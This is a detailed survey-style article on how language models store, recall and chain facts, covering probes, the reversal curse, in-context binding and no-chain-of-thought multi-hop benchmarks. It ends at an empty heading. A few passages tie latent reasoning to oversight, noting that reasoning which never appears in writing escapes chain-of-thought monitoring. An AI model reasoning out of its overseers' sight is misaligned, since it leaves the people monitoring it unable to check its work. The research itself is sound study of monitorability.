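A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. To test whether a model represents which state a city is in, a researcher could collect the vectors at the last token of many city names, label each with the right state, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information that can be used to work out the state.

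But the probe might have learned the relation itself instead of reading it from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on a control task that only the probe could have learned. For the cities, this would mean giving each one a random state and keeping that label wherever the city appears. The model can't contain these labels, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 90% on real states and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is very weak evidence that the model represents the relation.

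*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. Testing the probe on cities absent from its training data also helps, because it can't rely on memorised labels for them. But neither precaution shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. For example, a vector can contain a city's population while the model is answering a question about the city's state. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's answer changes.

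### Facts don't sit in one place

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports Meng and colleagues on where recall happens. It repeated causal tracing on four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found the early MLP site at the subject and the late attention site at the answer in all four.

The idea that one layer holds a fact is less well supported. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject for the model to answer correctly. For example, in the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". They then tested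 which layers below that point they could skip, by replacing those layers' vectors with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates.

Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 facts per model and found that the subject needed no further processing after layer 4.6 of 32 on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The necessary paths averaged 5.9 and 8.0 layers, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers. In over 80% of cases, they also found a different set of layers that could do the same processing, usually longer and deeper in the network.

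It isn't clear that the models use these backup routes in normal runs. They may be leftovers from training that work only when someone intervenes. They still complicate experiments, because when a researcher removes a layer and a backup takes over, the layer can seem unnecessary even if it is important in normal use. Backup routes may also help explain why the best layers for editing a fact are often not the ones that causal tracing identifies.

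### When one matrix is enough

By the middle layers, the vector at "Miles Davis" contains many facts about Miles Davis, including the instrument he played. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations, multiplying the subject's vector by a single matrix and adding a constant vector gives nearly the same result as the model's own processing over several layers. This is close to the scheme that Paccanaro and Hinton built by hand in 2000, but the language model learned it through ordinary training on text.

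Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and F(s) the vector from which the model reads out the answer after the last layer. F covers everything in between and is far from linear in general. But any smooth function looks straight close up. The Jacobian J(s) is a table of slopes, giving how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed it for eight example subjects and took averages:

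W = average of J(sᵢ)
b = average of F(sᵢ) − J(sᵢ)·sᵢ
Prediction for a new subject = β·W·s + b

If each vector were a single number, this approximation would be a tangent line. For example, if F equals 7 and has slope 3 at s = 2, the line is 3s + 1, which predicts 16 at s = 5. If F is actually close to 16 there, and the line also fits at other points, F is nearly linear. The factor β corrects for slopes that are too shallow. Without it, the constant part dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

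Hernandez and colleagues then compared the map's top answer for new subjects with the model's own. They call the rate of agreement "faithfulness", but "match rate" is a safer name because it compares only the answers. They tested 47 relations, including facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes, and used only examples that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on more than half of the subjects.

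A linear map failed badly on some of the other relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies in the test, but no linear method reproduced its answers for more than 6% of them. The relations with the worst results were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because one linear map can't separate so many possible answers.

They also ran the map backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they subtracted his output vector from that of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and used an approximate inverse of W to calculate the change to s. On selected relations, this changed the answer about as often as replacing s with the other subject's vector. The result is stronger evidence than a match rate because it shows that the model responds to the directions the map picks out.

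The map can also recover facts that the model doesn't output. The researchers gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that each stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then started the same sentence a third time. The model ranked the true answer first for only 2% of the prompts, while the map, applied to the subject's vector, did so for 54%.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where the match rate was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They think the match rate depends less on the relation than on what the subject's vector already makes prominent. To test this, they adapted the Jacobian lens, which reads out the words a model is ready to output, and applied it to prompts like "France is known for". How highly the lens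 ranked the model's answers predicted the match rates of 28 relations fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74), although it had no information about the relation.

Some high match rates are less impressive than they look, because these tests score only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model which university each of 91 people had attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. A map that always gives "University" would therefore score 59% without using any information about the person.

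*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why linear maps work. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 made-up subjects. Each subject's vector became roughly a sum of the vectors for all its attributes, and the MLP learned to select the attribute that matched the relation in the question. They then froze the network and gave the subjects new vectors built from new facts. The network answered many questions about those facts with no further training, so the MLP couldn't have been storing the old ones. When the vectors were too short, most errors were the right subject's answer to the wrong relation, like giving someone's occupation as their birthplace. Trained probes also found linearly encoded attributes in five real language models, but that evidence is only correlational.

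Good maps for two single relations don't show that the model can chain them. In knowledge graph embeddings that use full matrices, multiplying the matrices for two relations gives a two-hop relation. The language model's maps can't be assumed to combine this way, because each one takes a middle-layer vector for the subject and outputs a vector used to predict the next word. For example, the map for "is in the state" turns the vector for Dallas into one that produces the word "Texas". That vector need not resemble the middle-layer vector for Texas, which the map for "has the capital" takes as input.

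### Facts that work in only one direction

If a graph database contains the triple (Texas, has the capital, Austin), a program can look up either the capital of Texas or the state whose capital is Austin. Language models often can't retrieve facts from their weights in both directions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this problem its name.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then prompted a model with the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word. Using made-up people ensured that the model had not seen the fact in the other order elsewhere.

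The usual explanation is that a left-to-right model learns to predict later words from earlier ones. The sentence about Daphne Barrington trains it to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer. Forward training fills in the part of a weight matrix that leads from names to descriptions and leaves the opposite part at zero, so when the model is given a description, the right name scores no higher than the wrong ones. The explanation also fits the account of recall above. Training teaches the early layers to add the film to the vector for Daphne Barrington, but not to add Daphne Barrington to the vector for the film.

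Other kinds of training do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved the models' results on reversal tasks. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text won't solve the problem, because many facts appear only rarely.

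Even with these fixes, the model may not store one fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if training explicitly makes the model predict the first entity. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the two directions separately, like a database with two triples where one would be enough.

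Reasoning in writing before answering helps somewhat, but *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) still calls strict reversal from stored knowledge "a persistent challenge". In its tests, putting the training documents in the prompt worked better. The reversal curse rarely appears for famous facts, such as the capital of Texas, because text about them comes in both orders. It matters most for obscure facts and facts the model was recently trained on, and it can make a chain of inferences fail at any hop that reverses the order of the training text.

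### Keeping track of facts in the prompt

If the prompt contains the fact, the model doesn't have to recall it, but it does have to keep track of what belongs with what, which is called binding. For example, after reading about a green square and a blue circle, it has to connect "green" to "square" and not to "circle".

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models attach tags, called binding ID vectors. "Green" and "square" get matching tags, and "blue" and "circle" get another matching pair. The model answers a question about the square by finding the colour with the matching tag. Their interventions supported this in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tried. Later papers, reviewed in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), suggested that the tags are simply positions in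 the list, such as "first pair" and "second pair".

Position turns out to be only part of the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed a patching experiment in which different ways of finding the answer lead to different words. They used two prompts:

| Place in the list | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
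| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the hidden state at the last token of prompt B, just before the model retrieves the answer, and pasted it into prompt A. If that state means "look at the second pair", the model will answer "jam". If it means "look for Ann", the model will answer "ale". If it points directly at "pie", the model will answer "pie". If the patch does nothing, the model will still answer "tea".

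The model used position, the name in the question (the lexical mechanism) and a direct pointer (the reflexive mechanism). In lists of 20 groups, position dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups. The model made up for this by also using the other two mechanisms.

The model needs the pointer when a question gives the object and asks for the subject, as in "Who loves tea?" In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't receive information from it, so "tea" in the question has nothing to match at "Tim". The model has to work out a pointer to "Tim" in an earlier step.

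Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. For one of them, a formula that combined the three mechanisms reproduced the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every item in the list as equally likely.

A text may give several facts about each person, so a position in a list is not enough to identify one. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. It found that the hidden states of the answers form a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Berlin is in the cell for person 2, relation 2. Moving a state around this grid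 changed which answer the model favoured, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) makes the strongest case that models identify a fact by its position in a list. Zhou measured how the model's state at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the state for a question about the first fact in a new list of four should make the model answer with the second. Across all the pairs of positions tested, this worked 84% of the time in a Qwen model, 54% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model. Random changes of the same size worked at most 0.01% of the time.

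Zhou also showed that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the state was closer to the one for the second fact.

Zhou concludes that models find a stated fact by its order, not by the name in the question. That is probably too strong for long lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely heavily on names and pointers. But the two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because Zhou also finds that later positions are closer together and harder to access.

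This makes some intermediate steps harder to read. Suppose a prompt states that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, among many similar facts. While the model is working out the answer, its state may contain something like "the second fact" instead of "Texas". A logit lens would then show no trace of Texas, even if the model was following the chain correctly.

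## Can language models combine facts without writing out the steps?

They can, but until recently they weren't very good at it. In 2024, the best models could usually combine two facts linked by a country, but almost never two facts linked by a year. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer some four- or five-hop questions without writing out any reasoning.

Models combine facts much better when they can write out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that first writes that the performer is John Lennon then names Yoko Ono, but models often failed when they had to answer immediately. If a model can't combine even two facts without writing out the steps, the much longer reasoning it would need to cause serious harm may also have to appear in writing, where people can read it.

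### Setting up the test

The basic test is to ask for each fact separately, then ask the combined question, and see how often the model gets the combined question right when it knows both facts:

composability = (both hops and the combined question right) / (both hops right)

Suppose a model can recall both facts for 80 out of 100 questions, and answers the combined question correctly for 48 of those 80. Its composability is 60%. Its compositionality gap is 40%, the share of those 80 questions where it fails to combine the facts.

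One correct answer about a fact doesn't show that a model can recall it again as part of a longer question, so *Composition Collapse* (2026) tests both the separate facts and sub-questions that match the steps of the chain. Among models with equally stable knowledge of the facts, performance at combining them still varied by more than 40 percentage points depending on their training, so unreliable recall can't fully explain the gap.

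The tester also has to stop the model from writing out its steps, as chat models do by default. In their paper on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues turned each query into a fill-in-the-blank exercise with instructions not to reason, and discarded responses like "1984, United States", which give the bridge entity before the answer. Many newer models also reason in text that users never see, so testers have to turn this off, if the company allows it, and check how many reasoning tokens the company's system reports.

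A model can also answer correctly by guessing. In one query, Yang and colleagues ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and "United States" would be a decent guess for almost any year. They therefore tried one version without her name and another without the mention of birth. If a model still answered either version correctly, they excluded that question for that model.

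The Johansson question is also flawed because she was born in the United States, so a model could ignore the Olympics, give her country of birth and be right by accident. In addition to their search for documents that mention both ends of a chain, Yang and colleagues excluded such coincidences, as well as names that give away the bridge entity, such as "University of Washington".

### The compositionality gap

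According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), Press and colleagues found in 2022 that OpenAI's GPT-3 models consistently failed two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts even when they could answer both hops separately. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that making models larger doesn't close this gap by itself.

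However, Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the queries in the celebrity dataset were open to shortcuts. All 468 pairs of a celebrity and their country's capital appeared together somewhere in one public collection of training text, compared with only 21% of the pairs of a celebrity and their country's name in Urdu. Shortcuts raise scores on the combined questions, so the true gap was probably wider than the measured one.

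Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again in newer models, using four tasks with 100 examples each: translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country a park is in, and giving the birth year of a book's author. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the model with 1 billion weights to 39% in the one with 405 billion. The largest model did no better than the one with 70 billion.

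Reasoning models did better but still made mistakes. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of these failures may have little to do with combining facts, because the prompts contained ten input-output examples and no explanation, so the model also had to infer the task.

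Small models still often fail to combine facts they know individually. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on 20 chains. Each model knew at least 19 of the 20 facts for each hop but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. The typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The test was small, and wording affected the results. One model went from 12 right answers to 14 when the researchers rephrased the questions.

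*Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained new models and tested them on what may be the simplest two-hop question, about a person's year of birth. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-hop version. On two hops, most scored close to random guessing, and only those with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Their lead mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

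### Countries and years

After all their filtering, Yang and colleagues had a dataset of 7,232 test cases, which they named SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They ran 41 models on it in 2024. The two best had these composability scores:

| Bridge entity | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| A year | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| All types | 7.6% | 8.4% |

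A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country a university is in. A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. GPT-4o scored 92.8% over the whole dataset when it could write out its reasoning, so it could usually combine the facts in writing.

The overall scores are close to the year scores because 6,975 of the 7,232 cases have a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 have a country, because most well-known facts about countries failed the shortcut filter. The 84.5% score for countries comes from at most those 166 cases, and fewer after the guessable ones are removed. The difference between countries and years is far too large to be noise, but the overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions, so it would be misleading to say that GPT-4o can answer 7.6% of two-hop questions in general.

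Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because training text often presents facts about a country together, or already combined. Even if no document links a particular university to a particular anthem, training gives a model a lot of practice at going from things in a country to facts about that country, and much less at going from a person's birth year to that year's Nobel laureate.

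On a similar dataset built without the protections against shortcuts and guessing, composability was about three times as high, so earlier tests without these protections probably overstated what models could do.

The best evidence that some of the successes were real comes from a much weaker model, OLMo 7B, whose developers published all its training text in order. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the two ends of a chain had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 110 cases, OLMo gave both single facts correctly at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered the combined question correctly at some point in 13 of those cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. So a model can learn to combine facts even when the two ends never appear in the same training sequence, though OLMo rarely did.

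### Chains of unrelated facts

A dataset from January 2026 tries to avoid shortcuts by joining facts that nobody would have a reason to mention together, rather than by searching billions of documents for pairs to remove. A question starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. That number then identifies an item in a list, such as the US states in the order they joined the union or the winners of an award by year.

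Here is a chain in the same style:

- **One hop:** Krypton has the atomic number 36.
- **Two hops:** The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 + 36 was Eugene O'Neill.
- **Three hops:** O'Neill's birthday was on the 16th of the month.
- **Four hops:** The element with the atomic number 16 is sulfur.

Probably no document links krypton to Eugene O'Neill, and one that links krypton to sulfur through his birthday is even less likely. The questions also have many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The dataset uses facts that models learned in their main training because models are much worse at combining facts added later by fine-tuning.

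Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and OpenAI's much older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions and, with written reasoning, 96.8% of the full questions, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failures without written reasoning. In that setting, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

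Accuracy also depends on which facts the questions use. On two-hop questions limited to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The dataset's builder tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier set left out.

Gemini's scores are also less certain because Google provides no way to turn off the model's reasoning. The tester wrote the start of each answer for the model and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but Gemini could still have reasoned without the response showing it. The tester estimated a slightly under 10% chance that this had seriously inflated the scores. The output limit of 20 tokens left little room for hidden reasoning, and raising it barely changed the results. Gemini also stayed near chance on four hops, which would be surprising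 if it had been writing out the steps.

Models had clearly improved since GPT-4. In January 2023, a researcher who expected them to keep struggling proposed checking this by 2026 with the question "What is uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death?" Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. The researcher's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 never got it right. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time, and 80% when meaningless text followed the question.

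### Why meaningless text helps

That text consisted of filler tokens, which have no content relevant to the question. In the January test, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. With it, Gemini scored 60% on two hops and 34% on three, compared with 46% and 18% without it. Filler raised Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% on two hops, but only from 5% to 7% on three.

The tester writes the filler and uses the same text for every question, so the filler can't contain any reasoning steps, although the hidden states at those positions may. A transformer processes every token in its prompt, so at each filler position it can attend to the question and compute something, and the position that produces the answer can then attend to the result. This lets the model do more computation in parallel. It doesn't add layers, so in an ordinary transformer the longest possible chain of computation from question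 to answer stays the same length.

It is therefore a little surprising that filler helps with hops, which have to happen one after another. The extra positions may give the model more chances to retrieve each fact early enough for a later layer to use it. Repeating the question several times helps about as much as filler, perhaps because every word in the second copy can attend to all of the first, while the early words of a single copy can't attend to later ones.

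The effect also appears on maths problems. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems without written reasoning. Filler that counted to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and rows of dots or lorem ipsum worked about as well. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to gain measurably from filler or repeats, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no clear gain on generated arithmetic problems.

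Filler can also lower a model's score. On the same arithmetic problems, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised the score to 68%. A test may therefore understate what a model can do if it uses no filler or the wrong kind.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a researcher wrote 24 new prompts, nearly all multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researcher instructed the models to give the final answer as their first token. OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 runs of each model, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

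Four of the questions form a series. The shortest starts from Belgrade and requires the model to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The second replaces "Belgrade" with the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The third also replaces "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth also replaces "Ulm" with Albert Einstein's city of birth.

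| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The researcher roughly estimates that Astra can handle four to five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two to three for Sol. The last row of the table is consistent with such a limit. Adding one hop, Einstein's birth in Ulm, cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, even though that fact is not obscure.

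The estimate can't be more precise than that, partly because nobody has a strict way to count hops in questions like these. "The inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name" could count as one hop or two, depending on whether the model has to identify the airport first. The researcher also suspects the hop counts in the published charts are one too low.

The samples are also small. Four right answers in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Running one question 50 times gives a better estimate for that question but no information about others, and all 24 prompts came from one person who was looking for the model's limits. Some right answers in this series could also be guesses. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so a model that skipped the chain and picked one of the matching elements might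 be right about one time in six. Astra's 20% on the longest question is therefore weak evidence that it ever completes that chain, but its scores on the three shorter ones are far too high for guessing.

The researcher first suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test questions or their answers in training. Other tests had suggested that Astra could solve, without writing out steps, problems that take a person about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models, and contamination would have explained such a jump. It doesn't explain Astra's success on questions the researcher had just made up. However, some facts in a new question may already appear together in the training data. Plenty of text mentions Belgrade's airport together with the inventor it is named after, so Astra might sometimes skip a link, though the researcher doubts that this explains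 most of the successes.

Hidden reasoning is harder to rule out completely, because people outside OpenAI have to rely on OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens. Astra's failures are some evidence against it. Astra got the question about Einstein, Ulm and the Danube wrong in 16 out of 20 runs, and a model that was working through the steps should have little trouble with that question.

It is unclear why Astra is so much better than Sol. The researcher suspects the reason is Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves when the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through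 their written reasoning.

### Looking facts up in the prompt

Astra made another large jump on a test that needs no stored facts. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues used this test and other benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to measure how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. They estimated that GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They describe their results as a lower bound because answering at once is unusual for a model trained to reason first.

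In the lookup test, the prompt contains all the facts. A prompt might state, in jumbled order among many similar statements, that Ann reports to Ben, Ben to Cara and Cara to Dan, and then ask who is three levels above Ann. GPT-5.5 got 63% of these questions right. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra got all 1,000 right, including chains of ten hops.

The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 isn't perfectly fair. Astra had a new system prompt, which told it to use "immediate-recall mode" and not to plan or verify, and it answered each question once. GPT-5.5 had a different prompt and answered each question eight times, with more randomness in its outputs. The better prompt may account for some of the 37-point difference. Filler tokens didn't change Astra's lookup score, which was already at the maximum, but 500 of them raised its competition maths score from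 77% to about 89%.

Following ten hops in the prompt takes a different ability from following four or five from memory. To follow a chain in the prompt, a model can search for the place where a name appears, copy the name next to it and search again, without using any stored facts about the people named. To follow a chain from memory, it has to turn each bridge entity into a representation that retrieves the next fact from its weights, early enough to leave layers for the remaining hops.

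In the January 2026 test, Opus 4.5 scored below 31% on two-hop questions and near chance on four-hop questions when answering from memory. When the prompt included a table for each hop, such as physics laureates by year, and repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Both versions used the same kind of chains, so most of the model's difficulty probably came from retrieving the facts, not from following the links between them.

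## In what order does a model resolve the hops?

If a model answers "Austin" by following the chain, it has to identify Texas before it can look up its capital. The model's layers run one after another, so Texas should appear in the early layers and Austin in later ones. Most experiments on two-hop questions fit this account. Pan and colleagues, in their survey, also describe latent reasoning as a layered process, with different parts of the network handling different phases.

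In a rival account, the early layers retrieve many facts related to the question at once, perhaps including Texas, Austin and Houston, and attention in later layers selects the one that answers the question, so Texas doesn't have to come before Austin. A checker who expects the bridge entity first may therefore see a shortcut where there is none, or mistake a retrieved association for a step in the chain.

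### Testing each hop separately

In the earlier of the two 2024 papers on latent multi-hop reasoning, Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

They first tested whether an indirect mention of Stevie Wonder makes the model recall him. They applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log probability of the first token of his name, which they call the entity recall score. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and measured the score again. At the best layer, the original prompt scored higher than the one with a different song in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest. When the relation was changed instead, the figures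 were 63% and 76%. Chance would give 50% in both comparisons.

The second test asks whether stronger recall helps the model use what it knows about Stevie Wonder's mother. For this, they compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt with its predictions after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½·H(p₁, p₂) − ½·H(p₂, p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the next-token probabilities after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the predictions disagree. They found the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the recall score fastest, and calculated whether a step in that direction would also raise consistency. At the best layer, the step would raise consistency in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. Chance is again 50%. Larger models were therefore better at recalling the bridge entity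 but no better at using it.

In the smallest model, at most 46% of prompts passed both tests, compared with 25% by chance. Success rates were much higher for some types of question. When the question asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, the second test succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models.

These results are evidence that both hops happen, but they provide little evidence about the order. The second test counts whether consistency would rise, not by how much, and it follows only changes made at one layer. The first test is harder to interpret in late layers. When the song was changed, the smallest model's result peaked in the last layer, where the recall score is essentially the model's prediction of the next word. A high score there may mean only that "Stevie Wonder" is a likely continuation.

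### Reading a hidden state with Patchscopes

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where the first hop should happen. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed a method that uses the model itself to describe a hidden state:

1. Run the model on the question and save one hidden state, such as the one at "Dallas" in layer 8.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, which gives short descriptions of a few entities ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with a placeholder, "x".
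3. Replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue writing.

If the model writes "Texas: Texas is a state in the southern United States", the saved hidden state was enough for it to identify Texas. In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the hidden states at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a model based on Llama. The states from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of Wales, those from layers 4 and 5 produced a description of the title "Princess of Wales", and the one from layer 6 produced a description of Diana.

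The second prompt contains nothing from the original question, so the model can get information from that question only through the saved state. But after the replacement, the model still runs its remaining layers, which can add facts from its weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore warn that the model may write things the saved state did not contain.

### The bridge entity first

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to study six models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They first removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without "the performer of". In this example, they then looked for John Lennon at the token "Imagine" and for Yoko Ono at the final "is". The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

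| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity, at "Imagine" | Answer, at "is" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity came first in all six, although in the largest model the gap was less than 4 layers out of 80. These averages include only cases where Patchscopes found the entity. It found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions, and the answer at "is" in 71% to 86%, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same questions.

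The model can use John Lennon at "is", the last token, only if information travels there from "Imagine". Biran and colleagues blocked attention between these two tokens in seven layers at a time, and also looked for John Lennon at "is". At least one of their methods detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. But in three of the six models, John Lennon became readable at "is" later, on average, than Yoko Ono did, so someone who read only that token would have seen the hops in the wrong order. This doesn't refute the ordered account, because the model could still have used the earlier representation at "Imagine".

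The wording of the question also affects where the first hop can happen. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has read both relations by the time it reaches "Imagine". In prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is", which Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied in *Back Attention*, the model reaches "Mozart" before either relation, so at that point it can only gather general facts about Mozart. On single-hop questions in Llama 2 7B, they placed this gathering mainly in layers 7 to 20, and the step that combines the facts with "mother" in layers 20 to 31. The claim that early layers find the bridge entity may therefore hold only for some phrasings.

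Tasks that aren't chains of facts also support the ordered account. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 3 to 8 billion weights examples of two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and capitalising it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". When they blocked attention to the examples from an early layer onwards, the models often did only one of the steps, but they did both when the block started later. The logit lens also showed the intermediate result peaking in the middle layers before the final answer overtook it.

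### Sending a late state back to an early layer

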